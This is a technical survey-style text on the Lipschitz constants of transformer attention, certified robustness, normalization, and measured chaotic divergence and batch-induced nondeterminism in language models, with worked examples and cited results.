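Transformers use context through self-attention, in which each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights also depend on the tokens, which makes attention's sensitivity to its input hard to bound.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the token vectors. For token i, attention computes a score xᵢᵀAxⱼ for every token j, turns the scores into positive weights pᵢⱼ that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and returns

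yᵢ = V Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ

Training sets the matrices A and V. Each layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Suppose that the tokens are single numbers, that A = V = 1, and that there are three tokens, at 0, R and −R. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are 1/3 each and its output is 0. If it moves to a small positive x, its scores for the other two become xR and −xR, and the weight shifts towards R. The larger R is, the faster this happens. At x = 0 the derivative of the output is

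2R²/3 + 1/3

which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, moving the token by 0.1 moves its output by 5.76. Since R can be as large as we like, no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for attention in general in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. The term 2R²/3 is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, and this variance also grows without limit in their proof. Adding bias terms to the scores doesn't prevent this. *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) gives a matching condition for the simplest kind of attention, where all matrices are the identity. The output is globally Lipschitz in the querying token exactly when the context tokens follow a "strongly sub-Gaussian" distribution, which restricts how heavy its tails can be.

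### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Language models have a finite vocabulary, so their input vectors can't be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues on these grounds that restricting attention to bounded inputs costs little in practice. If no token is longer than R, then Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the Lipschitz constant of one head by

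√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

For large R, the bound grows like R²√n. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1 and R = 10, it is about 3,500 for 100 tokens and 35,000 for 10,000 tokens. The factor √n arises because all n tokens can attend to the same one. Moving that token by δ then moves each of the n outputs by δ, for a total Euclidean distance of √n·δ. Language models usually mask attention so that each token attends only to earlier ones, but the bound keeps the same form, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

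A second bound doesn't depend on length at all:

‖V‖·(1 + 3‖A‖R²)·exp(2‖A‖R²)

With both norms equal to 1, this bound is about 30 when R = 1, which is smaller than the first bound for sequences longer than 58 tokens. When R = 10, it exceeds 10⁸⁹. The tokens in trained models are large enough that the first bound is the relevant one.

Castin and colleagues also computed the local constant of single attention layers in two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constant grew with passage length n, roughly like n^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √n on inputs built to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages had larger token vectors.

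These bounds ignore where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include it. At a given input, they bound the norm of a head's Jacobian by

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²·‖A‖·m)

where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of tokens, and m measures how sharply the softmax responds to a change in scores. For a token whose two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, the response is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). That is 0.5 if the attention is split evenly between two tokens, 0.02 if one token has 99% and another 1%, and 0.005 if it is spread evenly over 196 tokens. A head is therefore most sensitive when it is undecided between two tokens. Concentrated attention isn't always safe, however, because ‖P‖ rises to √n if every token attends to the same one.

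For the three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the bounds compare as follows.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual norm of the Jacobian | 67 |
| Bound of Yudin and colleagues, at this input | 134 |
| Bound of Castin and colleagues, for any three tokens within 10 of zero | 625 |

The tighter bound holds only at a single input. A certificate must use the largest value of m over a whole region, and m rises from 0.02 to 0.5 when a perturbation turns a 99-to-1 split into an even one.

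Yudin and colleagues also turned m into a training penalty, which makes the network less sensitive but still far from robust. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, one version of the penalty raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% under an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 4/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, with changes of up to 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

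### What normalization changes

Most transformers normalize each token before attention. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides a vector of d numbers by its length, then multiplies it by √d and by trained scale factors. With scale factors of 1 and d = 768, as in GPT-2, every token has length 27.7, whatever the input was. This gives the missing limit R, so the bounds above apply.

But the normalization layer is itself sensitive to small changes in short tokens. If a token of length 0.001 moves sideways by 0.001, its direction turns by 45 degrees and its RMSNorm output moves by about 21. The same shift would change the output even more if the token were shorter. Implementations therefore add a small constant ε under the square root in the divisor. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) cites a Lipschitz constant of |γ|/√ε for the related LayerNorm, where γ is the scale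 factor. For γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this constant is 1,000.

A transformer that normalizes the input of every block this way has a finite Lipschitz constant, but not a useful one, since 24 normalization layers alone can contribute a factor of 10⁷² to a product bound.

Some blocks other than attention also need normalized inputs. Many recent models use SwiGLU layers, which multiply two functions of the input, or squared ReLU activations, whose slope grows with the input. Pethick finds that both need normalized inputs to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and that the constant then depends on both the spectral norms of the weight matrices and the norms of their rows.

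### Replacing the parts without a bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the product in the scores with a negative squared distance, so that tokens attend to nearby tokens. In the three-token example, the tokens at 10 and −10 would get weights of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so their spread would no longer matter. The construction requires the query and key matrices to be equal. Its Lipschitz constant then grows at most like log n when measured by the largest single difference, and at most like √n·log n in Euclidean distance.

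They tested how bounding sensitivity affects performance on character-level language modelling, using up to 18 layers and a fixed learning rate. Ordinary attention reached a test loss of 1.017 with 8 layers and failed to train beyond 10. Distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers. When they also divided each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, the loss was much worse in shallow models (1.246 against 1.061 with two layers) but fell to 1.029 with 16. They call this version contractive, but the term applies only to the attention branch f. The full layer computes x + f(x), which can still nearly double the difference between two inputs.

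LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues, 2023), a vision transformer, replaces every component that lacks a bound. It computes attention scores from the cosine of the angle between vectors, which can't exceed 1. Instead of LayerNorm it uses CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it gives each residual branch a small trained weight. The cosine still requires dividing by a vector's length, so the bound again contains 1/√ε. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the official code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound. *ROAD* (2026) also uses cosine attention, with a limited temperature, and scaled residual branches to derive a bound for a transformer head. That bound applies only to a specified set of inputs.

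Another option is to make the columns of P sum to 1 as well as the rows. No token can then collect everyone's attention, ‖P‖ is 1, and the √n from averaging disappears. Pethick uses this, with normalized inputs and constrained weights, for models that apply the same block many times to refine an answer. If u is the encoded question, one such update is

z⁺ = βu + (1 − β)T(z)

The loop contracts whenever (1 − β)L < 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the block T. With β = 1/2, the block can stretch differences by any factor below 2 and the effect of the starting state still fades. Existing models of this type usually add the question to the state, as in x⁺ = S(u + x). Pethick shows that this is the same update with β = 1/2 and T(z) = S(2z). Because T doubles its input before applying the trained block S, the contraction condition requires S to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, which ordinary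 training does not ensure.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output instead of adding it:

x⁺ = x − η·(weighted average of the vectors Axⱼ)

In one dimension with A = 1 and a fixed context, the derivative of the weighted average is the variance of the context tokens, which lies between 0 and 100 if the tokens are all within 10 of zero. The derivative of x⁺ is 1 minus the product of η and this variance, so it stays between −1 and 1 as long as η is at most 0.02. The spread of the tokens made ordinary attention unbounded, but here it only limits the step size η.

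Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built from such layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and Lipschitz in the context, provided that the tokens lie in a bounded region. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of tokens. So limiting sensitivity to the query to 1 doesn't in principle stop a transformer from approximating any of these functions, though training might fail to find the approximation. Sensitivity to the context is also bounded, but that bound depends on the region and the depth, and may be large.

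### Language models with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models whose bound holds throughout training. They removed all normalization layers, replaced squared ReLU by a rescaled smooth activation with slope at most 1, and divided attention scores by the head dimension d instead of the usual √d. With N residual connections, they replaced x + block(x) by

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x)

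If the block has Lipschitz constant 1, the usual form can double a difference at every layer, while this one never enlarges it.

They also capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. One method, spectral normalization, scales the whole matrix so that its largest singular value equals the cap. Another, which they call spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value σ with σ − ασ³ and then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 1 to 0.973 and leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. Spectral soft cap suits the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so one can choose α just large enough to cancel the growth from each step.

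A small model with a sensitivity bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time with 60% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. The model also had a lower loss than a public baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. The larger test used a model with 145 million parameters and text from the internet.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
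|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

With no cap and no normalization, the same architecture failed to train. A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half, and matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Even so, the largest activation in that model over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The gap partly reflects the choice of baseline, since another model without a bound had a largest activation of 1,464 and 37.4% accuracy.

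The table doesn't prove that an accurate language model must have a large Lipschitz constant. As with image classifiers, dividing the last model's output scores by 10²⁶⁴ would lower its bound to 1 without changing any top prediction or certified radius.

Even the bound of 10 guarantees very little, because it applies to the root-mean-square (RMS) size of vectors, which averages over coordinates. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a change of RMS size 1 in the scores can reduce the top token's lead by as much as √(2 × 50,000) ≈ 316. With a lead of 3, the prediction would therefore be guaranteed to stay the same only under changes to the token embeddings of RMS size up to 3/(10 × 316), or about 0.001. Swapping one token for another typically changes the embedding by an amount on the order of 1.

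Newhouse and colleagues give evidence that a lower sensitivity bound is associated with robustness. They trained two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% clean accuracy but with bounds of 15.2 and 7618.8. Under attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. It was less confident on clean images, but its confidence fell more slowly. Neither network contains attention, and the attacks measure robustness without certifying it. The networks also differ in optimizer and in how training limited their weights, so the bound may not be the only cause of the difference in robustness.

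### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

The model has 12 attention blocks and 12 fully connected blocks, each with a residual weight of 1/24. A simplified calculation shows where the number comes from.

The first step is to bound the activations. A fully connected block contains two matrices of norm up to 16, so it can multiply a token's size by up to 16 × 16/1.13 ≈ 227. Mixing with the residual connection reduces this growth to at most 23/24 + 227/24 ≈ 10.4. The same reasoning gives about 4.5 for an attention block, whose output is divided by 3. Each pair of blocks can therefore enlarge the activations up to 47-fold, and after eleven pairs the bound on their size is about 10¹⁸.

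The Lipschitz bound for attention grows with the square of the activations, because it multiplies the size of the values by the size of the queries or keys. At the twelfth attention block, that square is about 10³⁷. Multiplying the squares for all twelve blocks gives 10²²¹, and the weight norms and fully connected blocks bring the total to about 10²⁷⁴, close to the published figure. With a cap of 1 instead of 16, the activations can't grow and no block can enlarge a difference in its input. The bound is then 10, and most of it comes from a final scaling of the scores by 8.

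The calculation thus allows for activations of 10¹⁸ in a model where the largest observed was 160. Putting 160 into every layer of the same formula still gives about 10¹⁰⁶, although the result is no longer a valid bound. The remaining slack comes from multiplying the layers' worst cases as if they always occurred together, which is also why the two-layer ReLU network had a bound of 4 instead of 1.

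A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is therefore compatible with a true constant of 10 or of 10,000. We can't tell which from small activations, because a function can have small outputs and still change steeply. To find out how sensitive a trained model is, one has to perturb it and measure how much its output changes.

LipsFormer's bound of 10¹³⁰ has a different main cause, the small ε in its attention formula. Newhouse and colleagues trained it with ε = 10⁻⁶, and the published formula then gives a bound of almost 400 million for a single attention layer, even if all weight matrices have norm 1. Twelve such layers with residual weights of 0.5 already give more than 10⁹⁹.

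### Certification of transformers in late 2026

Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Pethick's November paper also uses its Lipschitz bounds to design and train models.

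Other work avoids a global constant by following a set of possible inputs through the network. Bound propagation computes linear upper and lower limits on each layer's output over a small ball of inputs, and it works with standard softmax and LayerNorm. It never certifies a false claim, though it can fail to certify a true one. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) applies it to transformers edited to remove a skill. The paper also runs an attack for each claim, so the largest radius within which the claim holds must lie between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack. The gap between these two values shows how loose the certificate could be, which can't be determined from a Lipschitz bound alone.

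*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates more flexible shapes than balls or boxes, using rules intended for models up to the size of GPT-2. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, sets built from paraphrases of a sentence revealed differences between attention heads that balls around the input did not. Paraphrases are also closer to the perturbations that matter for text, because most points in an embedding-space ball don't correspond to any text.

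## Measuring divergence in language models

A bound such as 10²⁶⁴ does not determine how sensitive a language model actually is, but we can measure this by running two copies of the model from nearly identical states and recording how fast their states separate. This estimates the Lyapunov exponent, but only for the trajectories tested.

### Two ways to estimate the exponent

Let F be one step of the system. The paired-run method goes as follows.

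1. Run the system until its initial behaviour has died out, and call the resulting state x.
2. Start a second copy at a small distance ε from x, in a random direction.
3. Apply F to both copies and record ln(d/ε), where d is the new distance between them.
4. Move the second copy along the line joining the two until it is again ε from the first.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and average the recorded logarithms.

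Rescaling in step 4 keeps the copies close. Without it, a gap of 10⁻⁶ growing with an exponent of 0.3 would reach size 1 after about 46 steps, and the distance would then depend on how large the system's states are rather than how fast differences grow. Rescaling changes the length of the gap but not its direction, so the gap gradually turns towards the direction of fastest growth as the steps repeat.

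The method averages logarithms because growth factors multiply. If a difference grows fourfold on odd steps and shrinks to a fifth on even ones, the average factor is 2.1, but the difference shrinks by 20% every two steps. The average logarithm is −0.11, which correctly indicates convergence.

The second method follows a single run and multiplies its Jacobians. It starts with a vector v of length 1. At each step, it computes w = J(x)v, records ln‖w‖, and divides w by its length to get the next v. The average of the logarithms is again the exponent. Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives alongside the ordinary calculation, gives J(x)v without building the whole matrix. This method doesn't require choosing ε, but it does require a smooth map and access to the model's internals.

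In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) compared the two methods on a language model at 448 settings and found that the exponents agreed to within 0.0041. For the paired runs, Jones used ε = 10⁻⁶, discarded the first 300 steps and averaged over the next 300.

### Rounding, step size and horizon

If ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the copies. Suppose rounding adds noise of relative size σ to each copy. In a simple model that Jones uses, the paired run then measures roughly the larger of the true exponent and

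ln(√2·σ/ε)

With σ = 10⁻⁷, this floor is −2.0 for ε = 10⁻⁶, which hides only very strong contraction. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the floor is +2.6, so even a contracting system would look chaotic. Repeating the measurement with several values of ε can detect this, since the floor depends on ε and a real exponent doesn't. Jones's early runs on 70-billion-parameter models gave spuriously positive exponents because one normalization layer computed in single precision.

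Rounding also distorts estimates of growth in a single pass. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the input of Llama-3.1-8B slightly and divided the change in the final hidden state by the size of the perturbation. One estimate was above 900, although the largest singular value of the Jacobian, and so the largest possible growth, was 615. When they averaged the outputs over 100 slightly shifted copies of each input, the estimate fell to about 600. But if the perturbation is too large, the response is no longer proportional to it.

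In a short run, a long transient can also look like permanent chaos. Jones continued 192 apparently chaotic runs from each of two sets for 100,000 steps. Of these, 176 in one set and 143 in the other did not settle into a repeating cycle in that time. The rest settled, some after 600 steps and some only after 97,500.

### A loop with a state of fixed size

The methods work best on a system whose state has a fixed size, and Jones built one from released language models. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one extra input vector x. It computes a probability pₜ for every possible next token t, and the next x is the average of all token embeddings eₜ, weighted by these probabilities:

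F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x)·eₜ

Each new vector replaces the previous one, so the context doesn't grow. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied in most detail, the state is a list of 896 numbers. Soft Thinking, an inference method, also feeds averaged embeddings back into the model, but it keeps them all in a growing context.

The temperature T divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the top token. Jones also varied a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations at one layer. This changes which tokens are likely candidates.

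At some settings the loop settles into repeating text such as "is it is it", and at others it doesn't repeat. Jones calls a setting chaotic if its exponent exceeds 0.001 and the state doesn't repeat within 32 steps. By this test, or close variants of it, temperature alone produced chaos in eleven of fourteen dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). In Llama-3.3-70B, 20.8% of 16,384 combinations of temperature and steering strength were chaotic.

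The derivative of the loop shows where the growth can come from. Let h be the model's final hidden state and J the Jacobian of h with respect to x. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores a token by the dot product of h with that token's embedding, so a small change δh changes the score of token t by eₜ·δh. The softmax then changes pₜ by pₜ(eₜ − ē)·δh/T, where ē is the average embedding. Adding up the effect over all tokens gives

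DF = (1/T)·Σₚ·J

where Σₚ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the model's own next-token probabilities. The network's sensitivity is in J. The readout factor Σₚ/T is large when several tokens with different embeddings compete, and nearly zero when one token has almost all the probability.

Suppose only two tokens compete, with embeddings 1 apart and probabilities p and 1 − p. The readout factor is then p(1 − p)/T.

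| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score leads by 1 | 0.0005 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Exact tie | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

At high temperatures, 1/T makes the factor small whatever the probabilities are. This allows a proof of contraction. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so the norm of Σₚ is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the two most distant embeddings. In Qwen2.5-0.5B that distance is 1.21, which gives a limit of 0.37. If L is the largest norm J can have at any possible state, the loop contracts whenever

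T > 0.37·L

Jones found norms of J above 7,000 at every steering strength sampled on two maps, so the proof can't apply below a temperature of about 2,700. Since these norms came from particular trajectories, L and the threshold may be higher still. In four long sweeps without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9, so the proved threshold is at least 1,400 times the highest of these. It is also far too high for practical use, since at T = 2,700 a token that leads another by 27 points in score is only 1% more probable.

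At low temperatures, the loop approaches greedy decoding, which must eventually repeat itself if the context size is fixed and the vocabulary is finite. But when the top tokens are nearly tied, the readout factor grows as the temperature falls, so a low temperature rules out chaos only if the top token stays clearly more likely than the others along the whole trajectory.

Steering causes chaos in the small model mainly by making tokens compete. Jones split the measured growth at 5,353 settings into a factor from the network and a factor from the readout. At the same temperature, the readout's factor was typically about 13 times larger at chaotic settings than at nearly unsteered ones, while the network's factor was almost the same.

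Two runs can stay apart even when both have negative exponents. At one setting of temperature and steering, the loop repeats "The existence" from one starting point and "is it is it" from another. Both exponents are negative (−0.13 and −1.19) because each repeating cycle attracts nearby states, but runs that reach different cycles never converge.

Jones proved that, in one small region and at an ordinary temperature, Qwen2.5-0.5B has a repeating eight-step cycle that attracts all sufficiently close states. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible rounding error. Near the cycle, the slowest-fading difference shrinks to about 1.1% of its size every eight steps.

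### Why one-step norms mislead

The average logarithm of the one-step Jacobian norms along a run is an upper bound on the exponent. In one set of Jones's runs, this bound had a median of 2.98 per step at chaotic settings and 2.57 at periodic ones. It was positive everywhere, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The exponent at the chaotic settings had a median of only 0.30, which means growth by a factor of 1.35 per step, compared with 20 for the bound.

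The bound is loose because, as with the layers of a network, the directions of greatest stretch rarely line up from one step to the next. For example, one application of the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) can stretch a difference by a factor of 2.06, but the result always points along the first coordinate, so the next application halves it. We can account for this by multiplying k successive Jacobians, taking the norm of the product, and dividing the logarithm of that norm by k.

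| Steps per block, k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | Exact exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the matrix | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.69 |

For this matrix, the excess over the exponent is exactly 1.42/k. Jones measured a similar decline in the language model at 24 settings, recording 32 steps at each. At the chaotic settings, the median excess fell from 2.72 for single steps to 0.32 for blocks of 8 steps and 0.036 for one block of 32.

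Blocks of one, two or four steps correctly predicted the sign of the exponent over the next 2,000 steps of the run in only 13 of the 24 cases, hardly better than guessing. Blocks of 16 steps did so in 22, so a short record was usually enough to predict whether close trajectories would keep separating.

### Ordinary generation

These methods fit ordinary text generation less well because its context keeps growing, whereas an exponent describes long-run growth in a state of fixed size. The paired-run method also requires moving the second copy back towards the first. This can't be done once the copies have produced different tokens, because there is no text a millionth of the way from one to the other. Experimenters therefore perturb the prompt's embeddings once, let both copies run, and measure the distance between them without rescaling.

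The distance between the runs soon stops growing. Normalization keeps the activations within bounds, so a distance that starts at 10⁻⁴ and can't exceed 1 can grow by at most a factor of 10,000, which has a natural logarithm of 9.2. Averaged over 3,000 tokens, that is at most 0.003 per token, however abruptly the runs separated. An exponent therefore has to be estimated from the early part of the run, before the distance levels off.

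Jaca and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning, and found that exponential curves usually fitted poorly. In about 90% of pairs, the distance stayed small until the first different token and then jumped. They therefore also recorded the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens before the copies first disagree. Unlike fitting an exponent, this doesn't require the distance to grow smoothly.

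They also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the perturbation could not spread and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, both runs often filled the window with identical tokens before the perturbation changed any choice of token. The perturbed prompt was then outside the window, so the runs stayed identical from then on, as in a network that stores its inputs in a delay line. With large windows, the prompt stayed within the window and the runs diverged, but later than with very small ones.

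Within one forward pass, by contrast, the same researchers found that a perturbation of one token's embedding grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The attention and fully connected blocks could each stretch differences at nearly every layer, but normalization then scaled them down. The perturbation's size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993). A second model, Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

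Random sampling adds another difficulty, which sharing random numbers between runs can reduce. In the earlier example, a perturbation lowers a token's probability from 0.501 to 0.499, and greedy decoding always switches tokens. Two runs that sample with separate random numbers would choose different tokens about half the time, even without the perturbation. If they use the same random number, they choose differently only when it falls between 0.499 and 0.501, which happens 0.2% of the time.

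Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, tested steering in Llama-3.1-70B using pairs of runs that shared a random seed. With the steering strength set to zero, both runs in each pair produced identical text. They then steered along five directions, one chosen because it separated repetitive text from varied text, and tracked the hidden state's position along that direction. Over 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature, with ten runs each, the change in the text's repetitiveness had a correlation of 0.842 with the later change in this position, but only 0.199 with the immediate change. The immediate change was therefore a poor predictor of how steering affected repetitiveness.

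### Plateaus and jumps

Rounding determines the response to extremely small perturbations. Islam and colleagues moved the input embeddings in tiny increments and recorded the final hidden state at each step. They used 100 prompts from each of two datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10 from each for GPT-OSS-20B.

At most steps, rounding removed the perturbation before it could have any effect, so the median ratio of output change to input change was exactly zero for both models on both datasets. A few steps caused sudden jumps in the output, which raised the mean ratio to between 260,000 and 8.8 million.

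These huge ratios come from dividing by a tiny step. If the input moves by 10⁻¹¹ and the output by 10⁻⁴, the ratio is ten million, even though the output has barely moved. The largest total drift was about 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset and below 0.0004 in the other three cases. The top token's score was on average 0.5 to 1 point higher than the second-ranked token's, and this gap hardly changed.

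The jumps matter when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two scores were nearly equal, then recorded the top token at each point on a grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time, whereas a straight boundary across a grid of that size would separate at most about 0.5% of neighbours. Rounding had replaced a single boundary with roughly 800 separate regions.

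The flat steps are compatible with the proportional growth that Jaca and colleagues measured, because the two studies used perturbations of very different sizes. Jaca and colleagues used perturbations above 0.0002, and even then they found that the response levelled off at about 0.0005, the spacing of 16-bit numbers. Islam and colleagues also found that the effects of larger perturbations follow the Jacobian. Higher precision moves the range where rounding dominates to smaller perturbations but doesn't remove it.

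### What counts as chaos

A deterministic dynamical system is chaotic if its trajectories stay within bounds, never settle into a cycle, and separate exponentially on average when they start close together. Jones's runs meet a practical version of this test over a finite number of steps. A single sudden jump after a near-tie does not, because it isn't sustained exponential growth. Jaca and colleagues describe their results as signatures of chaos and acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the exponential growth rate. Islam and colleagues use "chaotic regime" for sensitivity to rounding within a single forward pass of fixed depth.

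Some published "Lyapunov" measures use a single trajectory instead of comparing two. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied two small models on 8,792 school mathematics problems. The models reason for six steps in hidden states instead of words. The paper's "Lyapunov sensitivity" is the logarithm of the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's length in the same run.

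That ratio can have the wrong sign. In the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 2ᵗ, a run can take steps that double in length each time, which gives a sensitivity of +0.69. But the distance between two runs with the same input halves at every step, so the real exponent is −0.69. A growing step length shows that a run is moving faster, but not that it would respond strongly to a perturbation. Duraipandian and colleagues also ran a test that does measure sensitivity, by adding noise to the input and comparing the result with the clean run.

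### Output shifts and wrong answers

Sudden changes within one run can still warn of mistakes. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed a score at every token by adding the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and previous next-token probabilities to the entropy of the current probabilities. The divergence measures how much the prediction has shifted, and the entropy measures uncertainty. They then took the highest score in each run.

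They tested this on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. When a wrong answer and a right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher peak 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and temperature, compared with 50% by chance. Using only the first 50 tokens, with greedy decoding, the figure was 61% for Qwen and 67% for Llama.

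Most of this predictive power seems to come from uncertainty. With the shift alone, the figure for Llama fell to 52%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shift measure saturates because they recorded only the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

Accuracy also varied with the timing of the peak. Among 100 runs of Llama-3.2-1B, the model answered correctly in 46% of those that peaked in the first quarter and 14% of those that peaked in the second half. Only 14 runs peaked that late, so the 14% is just two correct answers. On ReClor, a logic test on which the models rarely answered correctly, high peaks were instead associated with correct answers, so a model can be wrong without any visible instability.

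Jones found no link between chaos and accuracy in ordinary answers after adjusting for question difficulty. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts for which its averaged-embedding loop was chaotic. After the adjustment, accuracy was 0.15 points higher on those prompts, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

### Differences caused by other users' requests

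Even with greedy decoding, two identical requests to a deployed model can get different answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation between runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how many other requests are batched with theirs.

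Jones tested how much such rounding differences affect the averaged-embedding loop. He ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the same start and in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. Within the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the layout was the same, the two runs were identical to the last bit.

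The exponent also predicted when the chaotic runs would separate. If the first rounding difference is d₁ and the exponent is λ, the difference should reach 1% after about ln(0.01/d₁)/λ steps. For d₁ = 10⁻¹⁵ and λ = 0.3, that is about 100 steps. The median ratio of observed to predicted time was 0.91.

Contraction gave much less protection in bfloat16, the 16-bit format most language models run in. Neighbouring numbers in this format differ by up to 0.8%, and almost all of Jones's pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

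Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on ordinary greedy decoding. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve configurations that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems, and the spread is the standard deviation across the twelve configurations.

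| | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 problems whose text diverged | over 90% | 2.2% |
| Spread in MATH500 accuracy | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Spread in AIME'24 accuracy | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Spread in AIME'24 answer length | 9,190 tokens | 0 |

The first two rows show that text and decisions can change by very different amounts. On MATH500, nearly every text changed, but overall accuracy hardly changed. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so switching one answer between right and wrong changes accuracy by 3.3 points, which partly explains the larger spread there.

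Jones compared individual answers on 256 GSM8K problems. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with greedy decoding and 21% with Soft Thinking, although Soft Thinking also made the model much less accurate. In three reasoning models that sampled ordinary tokens, the same change altered between 10% and 22% of answers, but none of the 477 answers for which both runs finished within their token limits. One model was also tested with a larger token limit, and 17% of its answers still changed, so these experiments don't establish how often answers would change if every run finished its reasoning.

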